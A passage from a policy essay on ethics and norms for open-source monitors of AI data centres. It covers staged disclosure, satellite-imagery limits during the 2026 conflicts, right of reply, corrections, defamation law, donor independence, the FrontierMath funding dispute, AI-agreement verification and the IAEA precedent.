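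**Publishing a figure without coordinates** would tell the public that an agreement's total is probably wrong without directing anyone to a building. The report would also have to omit the operator's name, the permit number and the satellite image, since any of these would lead a reader to the site. But suspicion would then fall on every large data-centre campus in the country, and readers would have to take the figure on trust.

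Partial disclosure can also let somebody else decide what gets published. Hanham describes a real case, disguised as a story about an invented country. An analyst had images of new construction at a secretive nuclear site and kept them private, but helped check a small article about the construction. Another institution noticed the article and published an image, which set off what a senior analyst called an international incident.

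Delaying publication is best for information that becomes less dangerous with time, such as the date of a chip delivery. It does little to protect a location, because the campus will still be there when the report comes out. Delay also gives the operator time to reply and officials time to visit, but investigators who set no end date can easily end up never publishing.

**Private notice to an authority** reaches the people who can inspect the site or look for a confidential declaration, and it does the least damage if the analysts are wrong. Two days after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, an analyst obtained a satellite image that showed worse damage to the Fukushima nuclear plant than the official evacuation zone implied. She had four hours to decide what to do, and because publishing might have added to the chaos, she sent her information to contacts in several governments and nongovernmental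 organizations. However, an authority can ignore a private notice, and in the invented case the authority may belong to the government that failed to declare the site.

**Silence** is right when the evidence is poor or when publication could get somebody killed. In August 2017, an analyst saw what might have been preparations for a North Korean missile launch. The objects could also have been shipping containers, and the American president was threatening "fire and fury", so the analyst stayed silent. Somebody else published shortly afterwards, but the analyst later reported no regrets.

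Staying silent about the invented campus was also right while the estimate ranged from 26,000 to 99,000, because naming the campus would have cast suspicion on a company without evidence. Silence is harder to defend once the estimate reaches 131,000.

The best course is then staged disclosure, giving different readers different levels of detail, or the same detail at different times. The analysts could use this hypothetical schedule.

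| Day | Who receives something | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator and the national authority responsible for declarations | The claim, the range, the main assumptions and a list of questions |
| 15 | An outside reviewer | The images, the permit, the full calculation and any replies |
| 30 | The public | The range, the chance of exceeding the threshold, the method, the replies and the location |

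If the authority confirms a declaration, the analysts close the file. If it asks for time to inspect the campus, they extend the schedule once, to a fixed date. For legal reasons, they never publish the floor plan or the contractors' posts.

The schedule releases the location because it is already in the permit register. For each detail, the analysts can ask whether a reader needs it to check the claim and whether it would tell a hostile reader anything new. The Federation of American Scientists points out that some companies publish their own locations, as Google does in a directory, and that other directories list many more sites. Withholding the coordinates of a site that is already listed protects almost nobody, though that may be different in a war.

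### Attacks on data centers and limits on images in 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Mint's *Decoded*. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian company Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes these strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's own data centers. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, calls such attacks a new front in war.

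The satellite companies reacted first. In March, Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to two weeks and expanded the area to include all of Iran, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Vantor, its main American competitor, limited who could order or buy images of parts of the Middle East. Both companies said no government had required the restrictions. Planet told customers it wanted to keep hostile forces from using its images against allied troops and civilians, CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* reported.

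In April, Planet went further at the US government's request. It withheld images of the area indefinitely and released some case by case if they were urgent or in the public interest, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced the return of Planet's Middle East images in July. In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarized a New York Times report of new American pressure on the companies. By the end of November, Planet had again restricted distribution at Washington's request, this time including Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). American officials feared that Iran was using the images to target US military sites,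 according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

The limits exist because of troops, but they also affect people who monitor compute. In April the restricted area included the Gulf states, and with them the site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the Federation of American Scientists had studied. Anyone who wanted to repeat that study would have lost access to one of the main imagery suppliers. Vantor exempted journalists in its news program from delays, but that exemption may not cover think tanks.

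Reporters found partial substitutes. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post used 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media to document damage to American bases. The Post checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images. A compute monitor could use Sentinel-2 images to follow construction but not to count cooling units.

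Epoch AI has announced no comparable change. Its map lets users step through satellite images of a site as it grows (Jacobs, *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*). The documentation for its *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) lets anyone copy and redistribute the data with credit, so Epoch AI can't withdraw a location once others have copied it. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's methodology still listed Vantor and Airbus as suppliers and didn't mention the attacks or the limits on images. Epoch AI may be leaving out some details without announcing it, but its stated practice is the same as before the war.

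Keeping that practice is reasonable for most sites. A government that can send drones hundreds of miles usually has other ways to find a large building. But the American officials' concern about Iran suggests that some governments depend on commercial images. Monitors also sort sites by importance, which saves an attacker work even when every location is already public.

Monitors should therefore adopt a separate rule for countries at war or under a credible threat of attack. They could publish national totals for these countries, give site-level data to reviewers, and hold back recent images until the danger has passed. A two-week delay like Planet's is meant for troops, who move, and would be too short for a building if the threat lasted longer.

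This rule has drawbacks. In *It probably will start a precedent*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with space policy, said Planet's decision seemed to affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. Governments also tend to cite security when they want to avoid embarrassment. A monitor should make its own decision, explain it publicly and set a date for reviewing it.

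### Asking the operator before publishing

Newsroom codes also support the right of reply that Bellingcat promises. SPJ tells journalists to diligently seek out the people they cover to let them respond to criticism or allegations of wrongdoing. The BBC presumes that anyone it accuses should get a fair opportunity to respond. It makes exceptions when there are legal or overriding ethical reasons not to ask, and a senior editor has to consider such cases. Typically, the concern is that asking would endanger a source or lead someone to destroy evidence.

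These professional duties are rarely legal ones. In *Mosley v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights refused to require newspapers to warn people before publishing details of their private lives, because such a rule could discourage serious reporting. Some countries give people a legal right to reply in the same outlet after publication. Belgium has had such a law for periodicals since 1961.

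Hanham shows why researchers should ask for a reply even when the law doesn't require it. In her case study, analysts trace a ship suspected of carrying fuel out of North Korea to its legal owner, a 72-year-old Cambodian who lives in a one-room house and helps at a family restaurant. The records are accurate, but somebody may have used his name. In the invented case, the company named on the air permit could likewise be a landlord that doesn't know which chips its tenant installed.

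A data-center operator who gets advance notice of a finding can correct it. The operator knows how many chips the site has and of what type, what share of its work is ordinary computing, and whether anybody has filed a declaration. A single document from the operator could narrow an investigator's estimate more than another year of images.

Giving a company notice before publication can also lead it to conceal information. It may take down web pages, ask an authority to remove a permit from its website, question its contractors, or seek a court order against publication. It may also publish its own version first. In March 2016, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists sent questions to the Kremlin before publishing the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies. Vladimir Putin's spokesman responded by publicly warning of a coming "information attack" several days before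 the stories appeared.

Compute monitors face a smaller risk of concealment than those reporters did, because an operator can't remove a row of cooling units in two weeks without leaving traces in the next image. But documents can disappear, so the analysts should save every page and permit, and buy the images, before they write to anyone. They should describe their claims and assumptions fully enough for the operator to find a mistake, but leave out anything that came from the neighbor or the contractors.

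Newsrooms often give a few hours or days to respond. The analysts have no deadline, so giving the company two weeks is fairer. They should skip asking for a reply beforehand only if it would put a person in danger, not because the company may dislike the report. If they do skip it, they should ask for a reply as soon as the danger ends.

A reply is evidence from an interested party, and the analysts should check it like any other evidence. If an operator writes "we have fewer than 90,000" without providing a document, they should print that as a claim next to their own figure. Operators will usually complain when an estimate is embarrassingly high, but a company that wants to hide its capacity has no reason to correct one that is too low. A monitor that accepts every correction without checking will therefore end up with totals that are too small.

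If a newspaper is going to publish the finding, the analysts and reporters should agree in writing on who will ask for a reply. Otherwise each group may assume the other has done it.

### Correcting errors

Even a careful monitor will publish errors. If it published ten accusations that were each 84 percent likely to be true, it would expect one or two to be wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were right would be about 17 percent.

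OHCHR's principle of humility covers correcting errors. In a criminal case, prosecutors and judges need to hear of an error because somebody's freedom may depend on it. A compute monitor's readers are harder to find because they include officials, reporters and people who have copied the data. SPJ's practical rule is to correct mistakes promptly and prominently and to explain the correction clearly.

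Epoch AI misread the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site. Its methodology now describes the mistake, including the wrong figure and its cause, to explain why identifying the equipment matters. This is more candid than a silent fix. But the description gives no date and leaves it unclear whether the figure ever appeared on the public map, so a reader who had used it would not know that a correction was due.

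Revisions are also slow to reach people who use the original figures. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, an infrastructure newsletter, cites an Epoch AI article on OpenAI's Stargate sites and warns that Epoch AI changed its method for estimating capacity after publishing the article. Less careful writers may still quote the old numbers.

A monitor can reduce this problem by keeping the old figure visible beside the new one and stating whether the site grew, the method improved or the analysts made a mistake. Only a mistake calls for an apology. The correction should reach as many people as the original did. If the analysts in the invented case found that they had miscounted the cooling units and that the right estimate was 70,000, they would change "very likely exceeds" to "probably does not exceed". They should put the correction in a headline and send it to the operator, the authority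 and every outlet known to have repeated the accusation.

Monitors will find mistakes in one another's work too. A code for mapping professionals, which the Stanley Center reprints, advises raising a concern with the person responsible first, and taking it further only if that fails and the problem warrants it. This advice suits a small field, as long as whoever made the mistake still corrects it publicly.

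### Defamation and abusive lawsuits

Defamation law protects companies, although data-protection law doesn't. In England, a publisher can defend itself by proving that a statement is substantially true, or that the publisher reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, and a company can sue only over serious financial loss. In the United States, a claimant normally has to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern is false. In Belgium, claimants mostly sue in the civil courts, arguing that the publisher was careless. Asking for a reply helps the publisher in all these systems because it is evidence of care.

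English judges distinguish between reporting that someone did something wrong, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. A publisher that relies on truth as a defence to defamation has to prove the meaning readers would take from the report. For "The company hid an AI data center", it would have to prove that the chips were there, that the company had made no declaration and that it intended to hide the site. "The campus very likely exceeds the threshold, and the analysts could find no declaration" would require much less proof.

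Even if a company loses a case, the legal costs can ruin a small group. In the 1990s, McDonald's sued two London campaigners over a leaflet. The trial lasted more than 300 days, and the campaigners received no legal aid. In *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that the proceedings had violated their rights to a fair trial and to freedom of expression. The court accepted that large companies must tolerate wider criticism than private people, though they may still defend their reputations.

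The EU adopted Directive 2024/1069 in April 2024 to protect people who take part in public debate from abusive lawsuits, known as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). It covers civil cases with a cross-border element. A defendant can ask for early dismissal of a manifestly unfounded claim, and the claimant must then show that the claim has substance. The court can also make the claimant put up money for the defendant's costs and, if the case turns out to be abusive, order the claimant to pay those costs and a penalty. EU courts must refuse to enforce judgments from abusive lawsuits outside the EU.

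The directive would probably cover a suit against the Brussels nonprofit by an operator based in another EU country. It doesn't apply to criminal defamation or purely domestic disputes, unless a country extends its protections to them. A company with a genuine complaint about a false figure can still sue.

Member states other than Denmark, which the directive doesn't bind, had until May 7, 2026 to write it into national law. Malta did so in 2024. Where a country has missed the deadline, a private defendant normally can't invoke the directive against a private claimant, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Before sending its questions, the nonprofit should therefore check the law in every country where the operator could sue, because the operator's first reply may come from a lawyer.

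### Norms for publishing estimates

Compute monitors should keep the newsroom rules on replies and corrections, but limit when they ask for a reply. A group that tracks 99 sites can't discuss each quarterly update with every operator. It should write to an operator before making an accusation. For routine estimates, it should offer an address for corrections and make sure somebody reads the messages.

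Open-source groups' commitment to publishing enough for others to repeat their work needs adapting. Investigators should always publish their method and assumptions. They should also publish the location, unless the site is in a country at war or under threat, in which case an outside reviewer can check it.

Compute monitors should be less willing than nuclear analysts to stay silent. A missile launch may be over in a day, and publishing the wrong thing beforehand might help start a war. A data center runs for years, so analysts nearly always have time to ask the operator, inform an authority and publish later. If a group decides to stay silent, it should record the date and its reason, then review the decision when the next image arrives.

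## Independence, work with governments and enforcement of a code

An operator that dislikes a finding will ask who paid for it. Under the Berkeley Protocol's principle of independence, investigators should avoid even perceived conflicts of interest and limit the effect of any they can't avoid. The Protocol gives no figures for funding, so a monitor has to decide how much money to accept from one source and which donors to refuse.

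### Bellingcat's rules on gifts

Under Bellingcat's *Fundraising & Gift Acceptance* (2025), staff research donors who give more than 5,000 euros, in one payment or several. Staff use open sources, as they would in an investigation, to examine each donor's sources of money, political ties, business and reputation. The board of directors decides on gifts above 100,000 euros, and the ethics committee settles unclear cases. No single funder may supply more than 15 percent of the annual budget.

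Bellingcat takes no money from national governments, political parties or politicians, though it accepts project money from bodies such as the European Commission. It also refuses money from companies its work focuses on and from their direct competitors. Compute monitors need the rule on competitors too, because a cloud company gains when a monitor accuses its rival of hiding a site.

Donor anonymity is the weak point. Bellingcat and its auditors always know who the donors are, but Bellingcat generally doesn't publish individuals' names, and institutions may ask it to withhold theirs. Donors whom the public can't identify may supply up to half the budget. Bellingcat has a good reason for this, since Russia declared it an "undesirable organisation" in 2022 and can prosecute people who fund such groups. A monitor whose donors face no comparable danger should name them.

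### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI names more of its donors than Bellingcat does but accepts money that Bellingcat would refuse. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more up to October 2026. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in listed donations with stated amounts. Its grants include $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public data-center tracker.

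The comparison with Bellingcat's 15 percent limit is rough, because that limit applies to a whole year's budget and Epoch AI doesn't say how much its clients pay. Still, Epoch AI could hardly meet it. Most new monitors couldn't either, because they would need at least seven donors giving similar amounts before they could hire anyone. A more realistic rule for a new group would be to publish its largest donor's share of funding every year and aim to reduce it.

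Some of Epoch AI's donors also have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000, led the first large funding round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, paid for one of Epoch AI's mathematics projects. The investors may since have sold or given away their shares, and nothing suggests that any of them influenced an estimate. But Anthropic uses data centers that Epoch AI tracks, and the list of donors does not show their ties to the company.

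Epoch AI also sells research. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, all of which use data centers on its map, as well as the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. It says it prefers projects with public results, cares about full editorial independence, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its partners. It offers in *Work with our experts* to monitor data centers for clients, including sites it doesn't yet track. A monitor that sells this service should state whether clients see estimates before the public does.

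Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. But investors could trade on its figures for chips and data centers, which creates a conflict of interest. A monitor could keep such investments and reduce the conflict by letting an outside manager choose the stocks and by banning trades around publication dates.

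### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-documented conflict of interest at an organization that monitors AI compute involves FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed that the model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. An updated version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

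In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Some commenters thought that contributors had hoped to help the world notice dangerous capabilities, but had instead given a developer a target to optimize for.

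Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that the institute had made a mistake. He said the contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to most of the problems, until about the time o3 launched. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not systematically, and it had not named the company. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems.

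Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the statements and solutions. Epoch AI was finalizing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it had requested before the November announcement, but the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

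The two accounts from Epoch AI are compatible if the contract barred it from naming OpenAI but not from mentioning an unnamed sponsor. In that case, Epoch AI was responsible for part of the silence. Its reassurance about the hidden problems was also premature. Besiroglu cited them as a safeguard, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said they were still being developed. The mathematician personally believed OpenAI's score, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before an independent test.

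OpenAI's side rests on a public statement by its researcher Nat McAleese that the company had neither trained on FrontierMath nor used it to guide the development of o3. Outsiders had no way to check this. Commenters pointed out that a company that has the problems can benefit without training on them, by running the test repeatedly and keeping whichever version of a model scores best.

Taking OpenAI's money was defensible, since good benchmarks are expensive and Epoch AI was free to publish unfavorable results. Its serious error was signing a contract that let OpenAI decide when the public would learn about the funding. Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start, and its funding page lists its work for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data.

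### What a monitor should disclose

A compute monitor's estimates can be biased upward or downward. A company raising money may like a high estimate, while one close to a declaration threshold would prefer a low one. Its competitor would prefer the opposite. Even honest analysts might look harder for mistakes in a figure that a client has questioned.

Bellingcat's rule is better for the estimates themselves. A monitor should not let a company, or its direct competitor, pay for estimates of that company's sites. If the monitor does unrelated work for an AI company, it should say so next to the entries for that company's data centers, because few readers who look up a site will also open the funding page. Once the monitor has enough clients, an outside reviewer could compare its estimates with figures that operators later disclose, to check whether its errors for clients lean in a different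 direction from its errors for other companies.

For each large funder, readers need to know how much it gave and for what purpose, who owns the data, who sees the data early, and whether anyone can delay publication. They also need to know what shares the organization, its analysts or its main donors hold in companies the organization covers. This invented note contains that information for the nonprofit in Brussels.

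> The nonprofit received 600,000 euros last year. A foundation gave 40 percent, and two city governments and 300 individuals gave the rest. The nonprofit has not agreed to keep secret the name of any funder who gave more than 5,000 euros. The foundation's founder owns shares in an AI company that rents data centers but, as far as the nonprofit knows, not this one. No funder saw this estimate before publication or could delay its release. None of the analysts owns shares in the operator, its competitors or its suppliers.

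The last sentence adapts a commenter's proposal in the FrontierMath dispute that outsiders regularly ask an organization whether it has undisclosed funders, which it could answer with yes, no or "can't reply". If next year's note left the sentence out, readers would know to ask why.

Investigators should disclose their funding to contributors before accepting evidence from them. The neighbor who emailed photographs to the nonprofit might have been happy to help a charity but not a rival cloud company.

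### Money and information from governments

Bellingcat would not accept the two city governments in the invented note. Epoch AI has done paid work for the British government and the EU's AI Office, and it says it can't always publish its work for governments on sensitive topics.

For a monitor that compares countries, money from a national government can be more damaging than money from a company. If the Belgian government paid the nonprofit, the country where the campus stands could dismiss the finding as the work of Belgian intelligence. Project funding from an international body to which both countries belong would be easier to defend, as would a contract that requires the results to be published.

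Officials can also compromise a monitor's independence without paying it. If an official reads a draft and remarks that its estimate is about right, the analysts have information they can't cite and will find hard to ignore. They should log the remark as closed source information and leave the estimate unchanged. They should also record who first suggested each site, because an intelligence service that wants to accuse a rival without revealing its own sources could tell a monitor where to look.

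### Open-source work in plans to verify AI agreements

If governments ever agreed to limit or declare AI compute, they would need ways to detect cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, considers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and assumes that some states will try hard to hide violations. A verifier would have to check that the chips did the work that was declared, and that no undeclared work is happening in known or hidden data centers.

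One proposal has six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if fully implemented, could in principle verify compliance by itself.

Baker and colleagues place satellite images and open-source information outside the six, in a group of 15 supplementary mechanisms that are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They would mainly help pick suspect sites for inspectors to visit. A state could evade them by building a data center underwater, disguising it, or spreading the work over many small sites. But few companies have built data centers underwater, so a state that hired one to avoid satellites would also create potential whistleblowers.

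Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rely even less on finding hidden buildings. They would mainly track the chips, which come from a narrow supply chain, partly because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras to check that none were removed. In the invented agreement, 18 sites with 5,000 H100s each would hold 90,000, and no single site would come near the threshold. At about one megawatt per thousand chips, each site would use about 5 megawatts, half the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect.

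Both proposals consider a state that deliberately hides a site, and they are right not to treat open-source work as proof in that case. But they probably understate its value in the first years of an agreement. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas open-source monitoring already exists. It would also help governments that have few spies or satellites. Baker and colleagues suggest that these governments could rely on a stronger state's intelligence, but they would have to take that on trust, while they could recheck a published calculation themselves.

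### The IAEA precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined open sources with inspections for decades. Countries declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared activities, so the agency began to look for what countries had left out. It now compares each country's declarations with inspectors' findings and other information, including news reports, scientific papers and commercial satellite images.

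When these don't match, the agency may request access to a place to resolve the inconsistency, in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement it approved in 1997. It normally has to let the government explain first, and it may not draw conclusions until the government has had that chance. Open-source information can therefore prompt an inquiry, but the agency needs an explanation or a visit before it reaches a finding.

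In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, and an American research institute published satellite images of both sites that December. IAEA officials visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The images could not have shown what was inside, but they made it difficult to avoid asking. The source of the opposition group's information is still disputed, which is why an inspectorate should ask how a monitor came to look at a site.

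Open sources can also clear a suspect. In March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a minister who had left office in 1989, a fact anyone could have looked up. A compute inspectorate could likewise use monitors' records to test one government's accusation against another.

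The precedent has limits. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself. Nuclear work also leaves traces. In 2008, inspectors found uranium particles at a Syrian site that Israel had bombed nine months earlier, even though Syria had since cleared the ruins.

Chips leave no such residue. A determined operator could empty the hypothetical campus in weeks, even though that would mean moving more than 11,000 servers, assuming eight H100s in each. If there were an inspectorate with the right to visit at short notice, the analysts should therefore write to it some days before they write to the operator. This would be an exception to the rule of notifying the authority and asking the operator for a reply at the same time.

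### What an inspectorate and investigators need from each other

An inspectorate that accepted outside reports would receive many bad ones, so it would need a standard format for them that let its staff sort them quickly. The table shows what the Brussels analysts would send if their latest estimate for the invented campus were 131,000 H100-equivalents.

| Subject | What the inspectorate needs | Invented file |
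|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where each item came from, and why the investigators looked at this site | Catalog numbers of the images, the permit's reference number, hashes of the files; a note that the permit, not an official or a competitor, first drew attention to the campus |
| Method | Every step from the evidence to the figure | The cooling-unit count, the assumed chip efficiency and a spreadsheet that recalculates the result |
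| Uncertainty | The range, the chance of exceeding the threshold, and what would change the result | About an 84 percent chance; the figure would fall if the chips were older or part of the campus did ordinary computing |
| Conflicts of interest | Funders, shareholdings and contacts with interested parties | The funding note, and a list of every official and company that has seen the draft |

The file should also suggest what inspectors could look at first. At this campus, identifying the chip model in the first hall would answer more questions than touring all the buildings. The file should leave out the contractors' posts and the neighbor's name, since inspectors who can enter the halls don't need them.

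Investigators should ask for several things in return:

- **An answer.** The inspectorate confirms that it has received the file and gives a date by which it will decide whether to act.
- **The result.** It tells the investigators at least whether the site was above the threshold, below it or already declared. A monitor needs this to measure its errors at sites whose operators disclose nothing.
- **Freedom to publish.** Sending a file does not oblige the investigators to stay silent, although they may agree to a short delay with a fixed end.
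- **Protection for sources.** The inspectorate does not demand the names of people who helped, and does not pass the file to the operator's government without removing anything that could identify them.
- **Public clearance.** If a published accusation turns out to be wrong, the inspectorate says so publicly, with the operator's consent.

Investigators should not ask to be paid for each confirmed finding, because that would reward them for accusing many sites and give them a reason to hide evidence that would clear an operator. An inspectorate could instead help pay for satellite images that any monitor may use.

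The second request would be the hardest to secure, because operators will want inspectors to keep chip counts secret. An answer limited to three options would reveal much less than a count. ObSINT already asks investigators to check afterward whether their work met its public-interest objectives and had unintended consequences, and a monitor could hardly do that without such answers.

### Who could enforce a code

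A monitor could promise all of this and then ignore it. Enforcement might come from inside the organization or from other organizations, funders or courts.

Bellingcat's ethics committee is an example of internal enforcement. Such committees act early and cheaply, but their members judge their own colleagues, and outsiders rarely see the reasoning. A team of four analysts who share an office can't form such a committee on its own. It could set up a shared committee with four other small groups, with each group lending one person. No member would vote on a case from their own group, and the committee would publish short summaries with the names removed.

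The European Fact-Checking Standards Network goes further, admitting fact-checking organizations only after outside assessors have examined their work against its code. ObSINT wrote its guidelines with support from the EU project that set out to establish this network, but nobody audits investigators against them. An audit would suit compute monitors well because much of their work is arithmetic. An assessor could pick ten of a monitor's published estimates at random, ask for the file on each, redo the calculations, and check the monitor's list of funders against its accounts.

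Membership matters only if somebody relies on it. Meta required the fact-checkers it paid to hold certification from a similar body, the International Fact-Checking Network. When Meta decided in January 2025 to end its fact-checking program in the United States, American fact-checkers lost that reason to stay certified. An inspectorate could give compute monitors a similar incentive by handling members' files faster.

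Funders could act sooner than anyone else. Coefficient Giving supplies so much of Epoch AI's money that it could make an annual audit compulsory by adding one clause to a grant agreement. But the few funders in this field support several kinds of work. Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have also donated to the RAND center that produced Baker and colleagues' paper, and Tallinn co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports both Epoch AI and research on verification hardware. If the same donors also decided what counted as good conduct, a monitor would have nobody to turn to when it disagreed with them. Their conditions should therefore cover procedures, such as publishing the method and correcting errors, and never the choice of sites or the findings.

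Courts have the strongest powers but use them late and only in some cases. Under the CJEU's July 2026 ruling, a monitor that broke its journalistic code might lose the data-protection exemption. OHCHR warns that violating someone's privacy can lead a court to exclude the evidence. But nobody is likely to sue a monitor for an estimate that is too low or for failing to name a donor. Lawsuits can also tempt groups to write vaguer codes, because a claimant's lawyer can quote a group's own promises against it.

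The most promising way to enforce a code is to combine a shared ethics committee with a small random audit. Several funders would jointly pay for both, and the results would be published. People harmed by a monitor could still go to court.

### Drafting a code for compute monitors

The Berkeley Protocol is a useful model for writing such a code. It began in 2009, when the Human Rights Center at Berkeley brought together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists. A 2017 workshop in Bellagio, Italy, covered the use of open sources to investigate grave crimes. In 2019, a workshop at the University of Essex covered ethics and a meeting in The Hague covered law. The drafters held more than 150 consultations, and the text was then reviewed, revised and validated before publication in 2020.

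Separate meetings on ethics and law let specialists work in detail. A code for monitoring AI compute would need a third subject, estimation. The drafters could give several groups the same images and permit, then compare the groups' figures and wording. They would need to rewrite any rule that the groups interpreted differently.

However, the participants in the three later meetings came mostly from courts, universities, law offices and human-rights groups. One was from Bellingcat, but none represented a newspaper or broadcaster, so it's unsurprising that the result suits lawyers better than reporters, as Pérez de Acha complains on PITG. A compute code written by Epoch AI, its funders and a few American think tanks would probably fit large American sites and organizations with paid staff best. The drafters should also invite residents near data centers, an operator's engineers, researchers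 from China and the Gulf states, people with experience of nuclear inspections, and volunteers.

The Berkeley Protocol follows two older United Nations manuals, one on investigating unlawful deaths and one on documenting torture. The manual on unlawful deaths appeared in 1991, and an updated version followed in 2016. A code for compute monitors would need more frequent revision because chips change every year or two. Monitors could adopt a short interim code within a year, date each version, and revise it annually based on the audits and the shared committee's cases.

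No organization is an obvious choice to lead work on the code. The Berkeley Protocol had a university center and a UN office behind it, which gave it both expertise and standing. Epoch AI has the most experience, but the code would apply to it more than to anyone else, so it should contribute without leading. A university without large grants from AI companies and an organization that has worked on nuclear ethics would be more credible as joint hosts.

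### Amateurs and small groups

The strongest objection to a code is that established groups would use it to shut out everyone else. Volunteers helped trace the missile launcher in the MH17 case, and they are often first at a site because they live nearby. An institute that received a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 can easily pay for an audit, an impact assessment and an ethics committee, but someone who studies satellite images in the evenings may not be able to. A government embarrassed by a volunteer's finding could point out that the volunteer belonged to no recognized body. In some countries, joining such a body might put a researcher in danger.

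Established groups also break rules. The full terms of the arrangement between OpenAI and Epoch AI, the best-known compute monitor, came out only because of a post on a public forum. A system that took complaints only from accredited members would have missed this.

Attaching duties to the claim rather than the person can meet much of the objection. Someone who posts a dated image of a building site needs to say little more than where the image came from. Someone who accuses a company of hiding a data center should provide a calculation, a range, a reply from the company and a disclosure of interests, whether they work alone or for a large institute. A volunteer who can't do that could hand the file to a member group and still receive credit for the discovery. The inspectorate should accept files from anyone and judge them by their contents. Membership should affect only how quickly it reads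 them. Drafters could test each basic rule by asking one volunteer with no budget to follow it for a single site.

Some unfairness would remain, because busy officials and reporters will trust a familiar name first. But unlike a secret finding, an open-source one can be checked by anybody who buys the same image and requests the same permit. If a volunteer is right, a recognized group can confirm it within days, and the code should oblige that group to credit the volunteer with finding the site first.
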